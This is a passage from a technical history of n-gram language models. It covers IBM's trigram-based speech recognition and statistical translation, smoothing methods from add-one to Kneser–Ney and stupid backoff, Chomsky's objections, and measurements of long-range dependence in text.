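The group then turned to natural text, and *Up from trigrams!* (Jelinek, 1991) dates the first results with a "large" vocabulary to 1976. People read aloud from a collection of laser patents, and the test used only sentences made up entirely of the 1,000 most frequent words in the training text. *Further results on the recognition of a continuously read natural corpus* (Bahl, Bakis and colleagues, 1980) reported a large improvement on this material. According to its abstract, the language model had a perplexity of 24.1, and the share of words the system got wrong fell from 33.1%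 to 8.9%. This text was far more predictable than a newspaper. By comparison, Jurafsky and Martin's trigram model of the *Wall Street Journal* had a perplexity of 109. By 1983 the group had a general account of the method, *A Maximum Likelihood Approach to Continuous Speech Recognition* (Bahl, Jelinek and Mercer), which paid special attention to estimating probabilities from sparse data.

Around 1978 the group took on the harder task of recognising sentences from IBM's internal correspondence, with a vocabulary of 5,000 words. They no longer knew P(W). The linguist Stan Petrick had promised to write a little grammar but never did. John Cocke, a computer designer at IBM, suggested trigrams instead, and the group estimated their probabilities from counts. They also had to smooth these estimates, because a trigram with a probability of zero guarantees an error whenever a speaker says it.

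They called the system Tangora, after a typist who typed 147 words a minute at a business show in 1923. They had promised management that it would run in real time by 1984, so they required speakers to pause between words and trained the acoustic model separately for each person. Bahl, Brown and colleagues (1988) reported in *Acoustic Markov Models Used in the Tangora Speech Recognition* that the vocabulary had grown to 20,000 words and that a new user had to record only about 20 minutes of speech.

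Lee and Chen measured how much the language model contributed to this success in an experiment described in Language Log's *High-entropy speech recognition, automatic and otherwise*. They kept the acoustic models and test recordings fixed and changed only the language model. With a bigram model (perplexity 110), the recogniser got 7.4% of words wrong. With a trigram model (perplexity 58), which uses one more word of context, it got 5.1% wrong, almost a third fewer.

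Such comparisons also answered Pierce's complaint that the field did not run experiments. When researchers train two methods on the same data and give them the same test, they can see from the scores which is better. Liberman considers this way of working, rather than any single algorithm, Jelinek's most important legacy. In 1986 Charles Wayne, who was starting a new speech programme at DARPA, as ARPA was by then called, required it of every group he funded. Researchers at first grumbled that the constant testing felt like kindergarten, but it gave funders proof of gradual progress. It also suited n-gram models well, since anyone with a large enough corpus could build one and measure its performance.

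### The same formula for translation

In the mid-1980s Jelinek and his colleague Robert Mercer spent their after-lunch walks looking for other problems that the method might solve. They came up with translation and the stock market. Mercer eventually left for a hedge fund, but first the group began work on translation, in 1987. The formula needed only new letters:

Ê = the E that maximises P(F | E) × P(E)

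F is a French sentence and E is an English one. The formula treats the French sentence as if its speaker had thought of it in English and a noisy channel had turned it into French. Warren Weaver, an American mathematician, had proposed much the same idea in a 1947 letter, quoted in lecture slides from Stanford (2008). He wrote of an article in Russian, "This is really written in English, but it has been coded".

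Modeling translation from English to French helps translate from French to English because, as in speech, the language model P(E) can supply information that the translation model lacks. For example, a crude translation model that only matches words with words gives "the blue car" and "the car blue" the same score as translations of "la voiture bleue". A trigram model of English gives "the blue car" a far higher probability, so the combined score favors the right word order. The language model can also learn from any English text, while the translation model needs texts that exist in both languages.

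The group took its bilingual texts from the proceedings of the Canadian parliament, which appear in both English and French. The researchers, who spoke no French when they started, submitted their first findings to Coling, a leading conference, in 1988. An anonymous reviewer replied that the field had recognised the statistical approach as mistaken by 1950 and added, "The crude force of computers is not science." Peter Brown and colleagues at IBM published the method in 1990 and its full mathematics in 1993. By 2009, the statistical approach dominated both speech recognition and translation.

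### Why was the trigram so hard to beat?

Jelinek recalls that the IBM group was dissatisfied with its crude model, which used only two words of context, and was "sure" that grammar would improve it. In 1987 he commissioned the University of Lancaster to mark up the grammatical structure of a large number of English sentences, so that the group could learn a grammar from data. He also hoped that the parts of speech (noun, verb and so on) of the preceding words would help predict the next one, but they did not.

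*Two Decades of Statistical Language Modeling* (Rosenfeld, 2000) describes one such attempt at IBM, a decision tree that predicted the next word from the answers to a series of yes-or-no questions about the previous 20 words. It took many months to train. Its perplexity was only 4% lower than a trigram model's, and combining the two lowered it by a further 9%. By Rosenfeld's rule of thumb, a 5% reduction makes no practical difference and a 30% reduction is rare. After a second disappointing attempt, researchers largely abandoned the approach.

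The ideas that did work added to the trigram rather than replacing it. *A maximum entropy approach to adaptive statistical language modelling* (Rosenfeld, 1996) combined ordinary n-grams with "trigger pairs", in which a word from much earlier in the text, say "loan", raises the probability of another, such as "bank". This cut perplexity by up to 39% and recognition errors by up to 14%. Errors typically fell by less than perplexity, since a better language model can't help where the acoustic model already identifies the word. Such models also took a lot of computation to train and run.

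N-gram models lasted partly because they needed only text, and the supply of text kept growing. More elaborate models had more parameters to estimate from the same data, so each estimate rested on fewer examples. Linguistic theory helped less than one might expect because, as Rosenfeld points out, it tries to separate what belongs to a language from what does not, whereas a recogniser needs to know how likely each sentence is. For example, "walk down the isle" is grammatical, so grammar alone can't show that "walk down the aisle" is more likely. Rosenfeld also suspects that n-grams "succeeded too well" and so discouraged work on anything else.

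Adding more text improved n-gram models only up to a point. Rosenfeld cites an informal IBM estimate that bigram models stop improving after several hundred million words and trigram models after a few billion. The text also had to resemble the speech being modelled. For casual telephone conversations, 2 million words of transcribed calls worked much better than 140 million words of radio and television news. People still easily beat the models in guessing games like Shannon's, so there was plenty of room for improvement. In 1995 Jelinek himself urged the field to "put language back into language modeling".

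The success also puzzled outsiders. Bob Moore, a specialist in formal grammars who heard Jelinek speak in 1984, remembers being sure that the approach "could not possibly be useful" (Google Research's *Remembering Fred Jelinek*), but he changed his mind over the following years. The trigram was still the dominant language model in 2003, according to MIT OpenCourseWare's *Language Modelling*, lecture notes for a speech recognition course. In 2014, Huang and his co-authors wrote that most leading systems still used n-grams or variants of them, although neural networks had begun to do significantly better.

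### From one component to the whole system

In all these systems the language model was one of two factors in a score, and it had no access to the sound or to the French sentence. The acoustic or translation model determined which word strings were plausible, and the language model helped to rank them. *A Brief History of Large Language Models (LLMs)* (Picone, 2025) describes some recognisers that ranked in several passes, using two or three words of context first and then seven to nine words on the remaining strings. An n-gram model can also generate text by itself, as Shannon had shown, but that text had little use.

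Neural networks made it possible to drop the reversal by Bayes' rule and estimate P(E | F) directly. The chain rule applies as before, except that the French sentence is now part of every context:

P(E | F) = P(e₁ | F) × P(e₂ | F, e₁) × P(e₃ | F, e₁, e₂) × …

Here e₁, e₂ and so on are the words of the translation, which the system generates one at a time. *Language Models*, an overview in *Communications of the ACM*, calls this a conditional language model and notes that the condition can be any text, such as a long document to summarize or a message to answer. A chatbot works this way. Its context starts with the user's question, and the language model produces the answer token by token.

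IBM's translator scored an English sentence's fluency, P(E), separately from how well it accounted for the French, P(F | E). A fluent sentence unrelated to the French would get a high P(E), but a tiny P(F | E) would rule it out. That separate check is lost when one network produces the whole answer, because fluency and fit to the input both depend on the same next-token probabilities.

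## How do n-gram models handle word sequences they have never seen?

An n-gram model built from raw counts assigns zero probability to every sequence missing from its corpus, and every corpus lacks nearly all possible sequences. A vocabulary of 50,000 words allows 50,000³ (1.25 × 10¹⁴) trigrams and about 3.1 × 10²³ 5-grams. A trillion-word corpus contains about a trillion trigrams, so even if none repeated, it would cover less than 1% of the possible ones.

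Trigrams do repeat, because a small number of words make up much of any text. Shannon's rule was that the nth most common English word has a probability of about 0.1/n. This is a case of Zipf's law, the linguist George Kingsley Zipf's observation that a word's frequency is inversely proportional to its rank. By this rule, a million-word corpus contains the 10,000th most common word only about ten times, too few to show which words usually follow it. There are also many rare words. In *On the information rate of phones, syllables and words*, Kamper (2026) counted 84,163 different words in 9.4 million words of English audiobook transcripts, and a third of those different words occur only once. After such a word, a raw bigram model gives a probability of 1 to whichever word followed it in the corpus.

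Most of the missing trigrams are nonsense that nobody will ever write, so a fairer test is to count the trigrams in new text that the corpus lacks. A large 5-gram model for speech recognition, with a vocabulary of a million words, contained 97% of the trigrams in its test text. The missing 3% would still make a model that used raw counts unusable. If the gaps fell at random, almost half of all stretches of 20 trigrams would contain at least one missing trigram.

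### Colorless green ideas

The best-known objection to statistical models of language is based on these zeros. In *Syntactic Structures* (1957), Chomsky compared "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" with the same words in reverse, "Furiously sleep ideas green colorless". Both are nonsense, but English speakers recognise the first as grammatical. They read it with the intonation of a normal sentence and the second like a list of unrelated words. They also find the first easier to remember.

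Chomsky thought it fair to assume that no part of "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" or "Furiously sleep ideas green colorless" had ever occurred in English. He argued that any statistical model would therefore reject both "on identical grounds as equally 'remote' from English", although only the first is grammatical. Similarly, a listener may never have heard "whale" or "of" after "I saw a fragile", yet knows at once that only "whale" fits. He concluded that probabilistic models offer no particular insight into some of the basic problems of syntax.

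The argument works only for raw counts. *Formal grammar and information theory* (Pereira, 2000) points out that Chomsky assumed a probabilistic model must give unseen events a probability of zero. That is true of the maximum likelihood estimate but not of probabilistic models in general. Pereira compares the mistake to fitting a curve to measurements. A complicated enough curve passes through every point, but it usually predicts the next measurement badly because it also follows random variation in the sample. A simpler curve that misses some of the points often predicts better. One method of avoiding the zeros had appeared in 1953, four years before Chomsky's book.

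People don't seem to depend on raw counts of word pairs either. Reali, Dale and Christiansen (2005), in *Colorless Green Ideas Sleep Furiously Revisited*, gave volunteers sequences from an artificial grammar to learn. The volunteers later recognised new grammatical sequences even when the adjacent pairs in them had never occurred in training.

### Add-one and Good–Turing

The simplest way to avoid zeros is to pretend that every possible n-gram occurred once more than it did. If h is the context, w the next word, c a count and V the size of the vocabulary, then

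P(w | h) = (c(h w) + 1) / (c(h) + V)

In the toy corpus of "the cat sat", "the cat ran" and "the dog sat", the vocabulary size V is 5, and "dog" occurs once as a context, followed by "sat". Add-one smoothing gives "sat" a probability of 2/6 after "dog" and each of the other four words 1/6, so "the dog ran" no longer has a probability of zero.

With a realistic vocabulary, the added counts far outnumber the real ones. If "want" occurs 1,000 times, "to" follows it 660 times, and the vocabulary has 50,000 words, adding one to every count lowers the probability of "to" after "want" from 0.66 to 661/51,000, or 0.013. Adding a smaller number, such as 0.01, does less damage, but Chen and Goodman (1999) still rate the approach as poor in *An empirical study of smoothing techniques for language modeling*. It also gives every word never seen after "want" the same probability, however common or rare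 the word is overall.

The 1953 method, the Good–Turing estimate, uses the corpus itself to work out how far to trust each count. If n_r is the number of different n-grams that occur exactly r times, then an n-gram seen r times gets the adjusted count

r* = (r + 1) × n_{r+1} / n_r

If we take one occurrence of a word pair out of the corpus and treat it as new text, a pair that occurred r + 1 times now occurs r times in what remains. Doing this for every occurrence in turn produces (r + 1) × n_{r+1} cases in which the removed pair has a remaining count of r, where n_r is the number of distinct pairs that occur r times. Dividing these cases among the n_r pairs gives the average number of times each should occur in new text. For unseen pairs the total is n₁, so the share of the corpus made up of pairs that occur once estimates the chance that the next pair will be new.

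Koehn (2018), in *Machine Translation*, checks the estimate on word pairs from the proceedings of the European Parliament:

| Times seen | Number of different pairs | Good–Turing count | Average count in test text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7,514,941,065 | 0.00015 | 0.00016 |
| 1 | 1,132,844 | 0.465 | 0.462 |
| 2 | 263,611 | 1.407 | 1.399 |
| 3 | 123,615 | 2.388 | 2.343 |
| 4 | 73,788 | 3.338 | 3.352 |

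The formula uses only the training text, but its estimates come very close to the results on the test text. A word pair that occurred once in the training text should count as slightly less than half an occurrence.

The estimate is less reliable for high counts, because few n-grams occur exactly that often. In the toy corpus, "the cat" occurs twice and no pair occurs three times, so the formula gives "the cat" an adjusted count of zero. The formula also gives every unseen pair the same count, including both "fragile whale" and "fragile of". In practice, researchers use it as one part of other methods.

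### Using shorter contexts

A model can get better information about an unseen trigram from its last two words, which are more likely to have occurred together. Jelinek and Mercer's method of 1980, interpolation, takes a weighted average of the estimates from the longer and shorter contexts:

P(w | h) = λ × c(h w)/c(h) + (1 − λ) × P(w | h′)

Here h′ is the context without its first word, and λ is a weight between 0 and 1. The same formula gives P(w | h′), so a trigram model draws on bigrams, which in turn draw on single words. In the toy corpus, one word in nine is "ran". With λ = 0.8, the probability of "ran" after "dog" is 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × 1/9, or about 0.022.

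The weights have to be fitted on held-out text. On the training text, λ = 1 would always look best, because no other probabilities fit that text as well as its own counts. A single λ for all contexts works poorly, since the counts for a context that occurs 10,000 times are more reliable than the counts for one that occurs twice. But there is too little data to fit a separate λ for every context, so Bahl, Jelinek and Mercer grouped contexts by frequency and fitted one weight per group.

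Slava Katz's method of 1987 uses the shorter context only when the longer one has no count for the word. This is backoff:

P(w | h) = d × c(h w)/c(h) if h w occurs in the corpus, and α(h) × P(w | h′) if it does not

The discount d reduces the counts of n-grams seen five times or fewer by roughly the Good–Turing amount and leaves larger counts unchanged. The factor α(h) scales the probabilities of the unseen words so that all the probabilities add up to 1. In the toy corpus, the Good–Turing count for pairs seen once is 2 × 1/4 = 0.5, so "sat" gets a probability of 0.5 after "dog". The other four words share the remaining 0.5 in proportion to their frequencies, so "the" gets 0.21 and "ran" gets 0.07.

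Chen and Goodman found that Katz's original rule leaves no probability for unseen words when every word seen after a context occurs there more than five times, because it doesn't discount counts that high. One unseen word after such a context in the test text makes the cross-entropy infinite again, so they reserved a small amount of probability for them.

### Absolute discounting and Kneser–Ney

In Koehn's figures, the Good–Turing count is lower than the raw count by 0.54 for pairs seen once, 0.59 for pairs seen twice, 0.61 for three times and 0.66 for four. Because the gap changes so little, Hermann Ney and Ute Essen proposed in 1991 to subtract the same number, D, from every count. Their method, absolute discounting, is

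P(w | h) = max(c(h w) − D, 0)/c(h) + (D × N(h •)/c(h)) × P(w | h′)

N(h •) is the number of different words that follow h in the corpus. The formula subtracts D once for each of them, so it frees a total of D × N(h •) for the shorter context. If D is 0.75 and a context occurs 100 times, the formula frees 1.5% of the probability when two different words follow the context and 60% when 80 do. This makes sense because a context that has already had many different continuations is more likely to have another new one.

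The usual estimate of D is n₁/(n₁ + 2n₂), which is 0.68 for the European Parliament pairs. Kamper still used this method and formula in 2026. Of the n-gram lengths from one to five, trigrams worked best for most of the units tested, which ranged from single speech sounds to short phrases.

With D = 0.5, absolute discounting gives "the" a probability of 0.17 after "dog", the highest of any word not seen there, only because "the" is common. But "the dog the" is ungrammatical, and "the" never follows another word in the toy corpus.

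Reinhard Kneser and Ney addressed this problem in 1995. Chen and Goodman explain it with the word "Francisco", which may be common in a newspaper but occurs only after "San". Absolute discounting would give it a fairly high probability after any context, simply because it is common. After "San", though, the bigram count already predicts it well, and everywhere else it should be very unlikely. The probability of a single word matters most in contexts where the corpus has no example of that word. So it should reflect how readily the word turns up in new contexts, and Kneser and Ney measured this by counting the different words that come before it:

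P(w) = N(• w) / N(• •)

N(• w) is the number of different words that precede w, and N(• •) is the number of different word pairs in the corpus. If "Francisco" and "yesterday" each occur 1,000 times, but "Francisco" follows only one word and "yesterday" follows 400 different words, the probability of "yesterday" is 400 times as high.

The toy corpus has five different pairs. "Sat" follows two different words ("cat" and "dog"), while "cat", "dog" and "ran" each follow one. Their probabilities are therefore 0.4, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.2. With D = 0.5, the single occurrence of "dog sat" keeps half its count, and the other half goes to the four words in these proportions:

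- sat: 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.70
- ran, cat and dog: 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10 each

The table compares the methods on the word after "dog", with D = 0.5 in the last two rows.

| Method | sat | ran | cat | dog | the |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw counts | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Add-one | 0.33 | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| Katz backoff | 0.50 | 0.07 | 0.14 | 0.07 | 0.21 |
| Absolute discounting | 0.61 | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.06 | 0.17 |
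| Kneser–Ney | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0 |

The surprisal of "ran" after "dog" is now 3.3 bits instead of infinite. (Working versions also mix in a small equal share for every word in the vocabulary, so that "the" does not end up with zero.)

Counting preceding words follows from the requirement that the smoothed model, averaged over all contexts, should predict each word as often as it occurs. Discounting subtracts D from a word's counts once for each different word it follows, or D × N(• w) in total. The shorter context has to restore the same amount. Since it distributes D × N(• •) among all words, the word's share must be N(• w)/N(• •). In the toy corpus, the expected number of times that "ran" follows another word is 3 × 0.067 after "the", 2 × 0.35 after "cat" and 1 × 0.10 after "dog", which adds up to 1, the actual number. With absolute discounting, the expected number for "the"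 would be 0.83, although "the" never follows another word.

### Which method predicts best?

Until the late 1990s, researchers had little basis for choosing among these methods. Katz had compared his method with others on a single training corpus and 100 test sentences. Chen and Goodman tested all the main methods on four collections: a million words of mixed English prose, three million words of telephone conversations, 130 million words of broadcast news and 243 million words of newspaper and news agency text. They varied the training data from 100 sentences to 10 million, tuned each method's settings on held-out text and measured cross-entropy on another 2,500 sentences.

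The amount of training data mattered most. Katz backoff did better than interpolation on large training sets and worse on small ones. Katz did well on n-grams with high counts, while Kneser–Ney was best on those with low counts. A badly chosen parameter setting could add more than a bit per word to the cross-entropy, which more than doubles the perplexity.

Chen and Goodman's variant of Kneser–Ney beat every other method they tested. It uses separate discounts for n-grams seen once, twice, and three or more times, because they found that the best discount differs substantially between rare and frequent n-grams. For the European Parliament counts, their formulas give discounts of 0.68, 1.04 and 1.37.

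Better smoothing also improved speech recognition, but only modestly. In Chen and Goodman's longer 1998 report, it lowered the share of misrecognised words by up to one percentage point, whereas adding one more word of context had lowered it by 2.3 points in Lee and Chen's experiment. *Language Modeling in the Era of Abundant Data* (Chelba, 2017) reports perplexities of 79.9 for a Katz 5-gram model and 67.6 for Kneser–Ney on a later billion-word benchmark, a difference of about a quarter of a bit per word.

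Kneser–Ney works poorly when engineers prune a model, deleting its less useful n-grams to save memory. If they delete a word pair, the model has to predict the second word from the number of different words that precede it, which may be very small. Heavy pruning raised the perplexity of 4-gram models of broadcast news from around 120 to around 200 with other smoothing methods, but to between 270 and 285 with Kneser–Ney.

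### Sharing evidence between similar words

Kneser–Ney gives "dog ran" and "dog cat" the same probability, because "ran" and "cat" each follow one distinct word in the corpus. The corpus does contain "cat ran", but none of the methods described so far can use the similarity between "cat" and "dog" to make "dog ran" more probable.

The same weakness affects Chomsky's example. If none of its word pairs had ever occurred, a smoothed bigram model would estimate every word after the first from that word's individual probability. Smoothing would remove the zeros, but the sentence and its reversal would still be about equally improbable because they contain the same five words.

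A class-based model gets round this by counting groups of words. In 1992, Peter Brown and colleagues at IBM split the prediction into two steps, first the class of the next word and then the word itself:

P(wₖ | wₖ₋₁) = P(class of wₖ | class of wₖ₋₁) × P(wₖ | class of wₖ)

Suppose the toy model has one class for "cat" and "dog" and another for "sat" and "ran". In the corpus, every word from the first class is followed by a word from the second, and "ran" makes up one of the second class's three occurrences. The probability of "ran" after "dog" is therefore 1 × 1/3, although the pair never occurred. Before any smoothing, "cat" after "dog" gets zero.

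Brown's group sorted words into classes automatically, using an algorithm that begins with many small classes and repeatedly merges the two whose merger loses the least information about neighbouring classes. Words that occur in similar contexts end up in the same class. With 50,000 words in 1,000 classes, the model needs about a million probabilities for pairs of classes and 50,000 for words within classes, compared with 2.5 billion for all pairs of words.

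Class-based models treat all words in a class alike, so a class of city names would make "San Chicago" as plausible as "San Francisco" if the two names were equally common. These models therefore work best alongside models of individual words. *A Bit of Progress in Language Modeling* (Goodman, 2001) combined word classes with longer n-grams, a memory of recently used words and other improvements. Together, these cut perplexity by 38% to 50% and word errors in speech recognition by 8.9%.

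Pereira tried this kind of model on Chomsky's two strings. In his version, a word can belong to several classes, each with some probability:

P(y | x) = Σ P(y | class) × P(class | x)

The model sums over 16 word classes. An algorithm learned these from newspaper text by repeatedly estimating which class each word pair involved, then updating the probabilities to match. For a vocabulary of 50,000 words, the model needs about 1.6 million probabilities. Without part-of-speech labels, it made "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" about 200,000 times as probable as the same words in reverse order.

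The result counters Chomsky's example, but it doesn't show that probability can replace grammar. In his book, Chomsky had already objected to statistics over word classes because a writer can put more adjectives before "house" than anyone has before, and the new sequence of classes is still grammatical. He also observed that ranking all strings of a given length by probability would mix grammatical and ungrammatical ones throughout the list. Linguists still disagree about the role of probability in grammar. Lau, Clark and Lappin explored in 2017 whether the probabilities of word strings could be the basis of a theory of grammar, and Sprouse, Yankama and colleagues argued against them in *Colorless green ideas do sleep furiously* (2018).

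Neural networks later took the idea of similar words further by learning an embedding, a list of numbers, for each word.

### Words that are missing altogether

All these methods distribute probability among the words in a fixed vocabulary, so a new name or a typo still gets zero probability. Chen and Goodman replaced every word outside the vocabulary with the same marker and counted that marker like any other word. This makes the cross-entropy finite, but the model then predicts only that some unknown word comes next.

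Kamper's n-gram model spells out unknown words sound by sound. If "groaned" never occurred in training, the model predicts an unknown word, and a second n-gram model then predicts its sounds. The word takes more bits to encode than a familiar one, but no word has zero probability. Large language models do much the same with word pieces.

### Does more text solve the problem?

In 2006 Google released counts of sequences of up to five words from about a trillion words of public web pages. Bicknell's *Introduction to N-grams* reproduces sample entries including "serve as the independent" with 794 occurrences, "serve as the indicator" with 120 and the misspelled "serve as the indispensible" with 40. Google left out sequences that occurred fewer than 40 times to keep the collection manageable.

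Good–Turing and Kneser–Ney smoothing take their discounts from the numbers of n-grams that occur once or twice, so they have trouble with collections that omit rare n-grams. Yuret (2008) designed a method for such collections. On a million words of mixed English prose, its perplexity was 31% lower than that of a basic version of Kneser–Ney.

Google's researchers also used text on this scale for translation. In *Large Language Models in Machine Translation*, Brants, Popat and colleagues (2007) estimated models from up to 2 trillion tokens, with up to 300 billion n-grams. These "large language models" are tables of counts too large for any single computer to hold, so the researchers split the work across many machines. In a 2008 patent application, Brants and colleagues describe a system in which each of many machines counts the n-grams in one part of the text, and other machines then add up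 the counts. N-grams that begin with the same two words go to the same machine, which can then do nearly all the divisions that turn counts into probabilities without data from the others.

They also simplified the smoothing, in a method they named "stupid backoff":

S(w | h) = c(h w)/c(h) if h w occurs in the corpus, and 0.4 × S(w | h′) if it does not

Stupid backoff applies a fixed penalty for each word of context dropped, with no discount or scaling factor. After "dog", the toy model would give "sat" a score of 1 and "ran" a score of 0.4 × 1/9, or about 0.04. The scores of all five words add up to 1.31, so they are not probabilities, and the model has no proper perplexity. A translation system can still use them because it only needs to rank candidate sentences. Brants and colleagues found that the quality of stupid backoff approached that of Kneser–Ney as the training data grew. With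 more text, more n-grams have counts, so the choice of smoothing method matters less.

More text also improved the translations, but each equal gain required doubling the amount of text. The usual measure is BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 based on how many n-grams a translation shares with human translations of the same text. Each doubling of the language model's news text added about 0.5 points, and each doubling of general web text added about 0.15. At those rates, a thousand times as much text would add about 5 points for news and 1.5 for general web text.

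Older text can even make predictions worse. Chelba compared two trigram models of Americans' Google queries. The model trained on queries from a longer period had a perplexity of 132, while the one trained on only the most recent months had 121, because people's searches change over time.

Even very large collections lack some word sequences, and they lack a larger share of the longer ones. The speech recognition model that contained 97% of the trigrams in its test text contained only 77% of the 5-grams. A 7-gram version was four times as large, but its perplexity was no lower.

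## What does a short context window miss?

In "The keys that Anna left on the kitchen table were gone", the verb is "were" because of "keys", eight words earlier. A 5-gram model uses only the previous four words, "on the kitchen table", and the nearest noun, "table", is singular. The deciding word may also be in another sentence. *The LAMBADA dataset* (Paperno, Kruszewski and colleagues, 2016) uses a passage from a novel in which Gabriel, Heather and Flannery talk about a craftsman. The last line begins "'And Polish, to boot,' said", and the next word is "Gabriel", since the other two have just spoken. His name last occurred 18 words earlier.

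A 9-gram model would reach "keys" and a 19-gram model would reach "Gabriel", but in 1956 Noam Chomsky argued that no value of n is large enough.

### Chomsky's argument from nested sentences

In "Three Models for the Description of Language", Chomsky pointed to English words that come in pairs, such as "if" with "then" and "either" with "or". Sentences can go between the two words, and those sentences can contain further pairs, as in "If either the train is late or the bus is full, then we will walk." The last pair opened must close first, so "or" has to come before "then". English grammar sets no limit on how many pairs can be nested this way.

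A finite-state model has a fixed number of states, and its next word depends only on its current state. Every n-gram model is a finite-state model whose state is the last n−1 words. Suppose a sentence opens m pairs before it closes any, and each pair is either "if … then" or "either … or". There are 2ᵐ such openings, and each needs a different series of "then" and "or" to complete it. If the model has fewer than 2ᵐ states, at least two openings lead to the same state. The model then allows the same endings after both, even though an ending that correctly completes one is wrong for the other. Since m can be as large as we like, no finite number of states is enough. A larger n only raises the number of nested pairs at which an n-gram model fails.

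The proof depends on unlimited nesting. Speakers rarely go beyond two or three layers, and a finite-state machine could handle a language with a fixed limit, such as five. Chomsky answered that such a grammar would be too complicated to be of interest. The machine would need to repeat its rules for ordinary clauses for each combination of words whose partners had not yet appeared, which means 63 copies for five layers.

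The argument also concerns which sentences are possible, not how probable they are. A smoothed n-gram model gives every grammatical sentence some probability, so the relevant measure is how many extra bits it needs to encode text. If distant dependencies were rare enough, a short window would add almost none, and only measurements of real text can show whether they are that rare.

### How fast does dependence fade?

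One useful measure is the mutual information between two symbols d places apart, which is the average number of bits that one symbol reveals about the other:

I(d) = Σ P(a, b) × log₂ [P(a, b) / (P(a) × P(b))]

The sum runs over all pairs of symbols, and P(a, b) is the probability of finding a at one place and b exactly d places later. If the symbols at the two places are independent, the fraction is 1 and its logarithm is 0, so the mutual information is 0.

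Lin and Tegmark proved in *Criticality in Formal Languages and Statistical Physics* (2016) that the mutual information between two symbols in an ordinary Markov chain falls exponentially with the distance between them. Markov's figures for Pushkin show why. The chance of a vowel is 0.535 lower after a vowel than after a consonant, and each further letter multiplies this difference by −0.535. When the dependence is weak, the mutual information is proportional to the square of the difference, so each extra letter leaves 29% of it, and ten extra letters cut it by a factor of about 270,000. In a chain with more states, the mutual information may fall more slowly, but it still loses a fixed fraction at each step. It also falls exponentially in the hidden Markov models used in speech recognition.

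Lin and Tegmark then measured mutual information in 100 megabytes of Wikipedia, 114 megabytes of French and 27 megabytes of articles from the magazine *Slate*. In all three it fell roughly as a power law, so each doubling of the distance divided it by about the same factor. A power law falls steeply at first but leaves far more mutual information at long range than exponential decay does.

Nested structure can make the dependence between symbols decay as a power law of the distance between them. In Lin and Tegmark's toy grammar, a sentence starts as one symbol. The grammar replaces it with several new ones and keeps replacing the new ones in the same way. If every symbol becomes two, symbols about 1,000 places apart typically have a common ancestor some ten generations back, so the dependence between them passes through about 20 steps of the tree instead of 1,000 steps along the text. The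 dependence decays exponentially with the number of steps, but that number grows only with the logarithm of the distance, which gives a power law.

An n-gram model with a long enough window could imitate the curve in theory. But even for an alphabet of four symbols, a window of 1,000 needs a table with about 10⁶⁰² entries.

In *Do Neural Nets Learn Statistical Laws behind Natural Language?*, Takahashi and Tanaka-Ishii (2017) disputed the evidence from text. They reproduced the Wikipedia curve but pointed out that the file includes the site's markup, which is much more regular than prose. Lin and Tegmark had themselves noticed that markup seemed to dominate the long-range part of the curve. In Shakespeare's works and the *Wall Street Journal*, Takahashi and Tanaka-Ishii found a curve that fell exponentially, then levelled off after about ten characters. They blamed the levelling on sparse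 data, since many pairs of symbols occur too rarely for a reliable estimate.

Much larger samples have since shown both patterns. In *Large language models and the entropy of English*, Scheibner, Smith and Bialek (2025) estimated the dependence between characters from about a billion pairs at each distance. They put the error at roughly the square of the alphabet size divided by the number of pairs, which is about 0.00001 bits for their sample and 0.0002 bits for Shakespeare's 4.1 million characters. Most of the dependence disappears within five to ten characters, but a weak remainder extends over thousands. In general web text, this remainder falls by only about a quarter when the distance grows tenfold. In Wikipedia, it is smaller and drops faster beyond about 1,000 characters.

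Measuring single pairs of symbols can also miss long-range dependence, because several words together may predict something that none of them predicts alone. *L²M* (Chen, Mayné i Comas and colleagues, 2025) therefore used the probabilities of Llama 3.1 405B and other large models to estimate how much information one block of text carries about the next. In books from before 1919 and in Wikipedia, this information grew as a power of the block length across thousands of tokens. In text from a trigram model it could not keep growing, because only the last two words of one block affect the next. With a vocabulary of 50,000, those two words carry at most about 31 bits, however long the blocks are.

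Longer contexts keep improving prediction. Scheibner and colleagues gave four language models increasingly long stretches of text and recorded the bits per character. On web pages and Wikipedia, the figure was still falling at about 10,000 characters, or some 2,000 tokens, although the gains beyond 1,000 characters were small. On poetry, it seemed to level off. They could not tell whether such differences come from the kinds of writing or from the models' training data.

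### Counts, trees and transformers

Measuring what a context window misses requires the lowest cross-entropy that any model with that window could reach, which is Shannon's F_N with tokens in place of letters. Counting cannot supply this for long windows, so Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026) used neural networks in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*. A network's loss sets an upper limit on the entropy, and as they trained on more text, the limits for short contexts settled on the same curve for several network designs. Each doubling of the context removed about 20% of the uncertainty that more context could still remove on a collection of simple stories, and about 17% on Wikipedia articles. The first few tokens therefore help most, but the gains do not stop at any length.

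*What's in a Tree?* (Das, Cagnetta and colleagues, 2026) compared old and new methods on this scale, with windows from 2 to 32 tokens. The main corpus was 529 million tokens of TinyStories, a collection of short stories written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The paper also introduced the tree-gram, which predicts from exactly n−1 tokens, like an n-gram model, but has no table of counts. It turns each token into a list of up to 1,024 numbers and merges neighbours layer by layer, so that 32 positions shrink to 17, then 9, 5, 3 and 2. A second pass back down the tree produces the probabilities for the next token. The largest tree-gram has 139.5 million parameters, whereas a full table of 32-grams over the vocabulary of 8,192 tokens would have about 10¹²⁵ entries.

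| Model | What happens as the window grows |
|---|---|
| Smoothed counts (tested up to n = 8) | Match the tree-gram at small n, then fall behind |
| Longest match in the corpus, mixed with single-token frequencies | Improves up to n = 4, then gets worse and levels off |
| Longest match, mixed with a neural network | Levels off at about n = 8 |
| Simple neural network with a fixed window | Improves up to n = 16, worse at n = 32 |
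| Tree-gram | Improves up to n = 32, close to the best models until about n = 8 |
| Transformers, and a different deep design called Mamba | Lowest loss throughout the longer windows |

Quite different deep networks reach about the same loss, which Das and colleagues take as an estimate of the true n-gram entropy. This agreement is good evidence but not proof, since the networks could all miss the same regularities. By this estimate, count-based models fall short of the optimum beyond a few tokens of context, and tree-grams beyond about eight.

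The comparison slightly favours the deep models, which trained on about six times as many tokens as the tree-grams. With equal numbers of parameters and training steps, tree-grams beat shallow transformers up to about n = 8, while deeper transformers did better with longer windows. TinyStories is also unusually easy text, on which a 12-layer transformer with up to 128 tokens of context reached a loss of 1.242 nats, a perplexity of only about 3.5.

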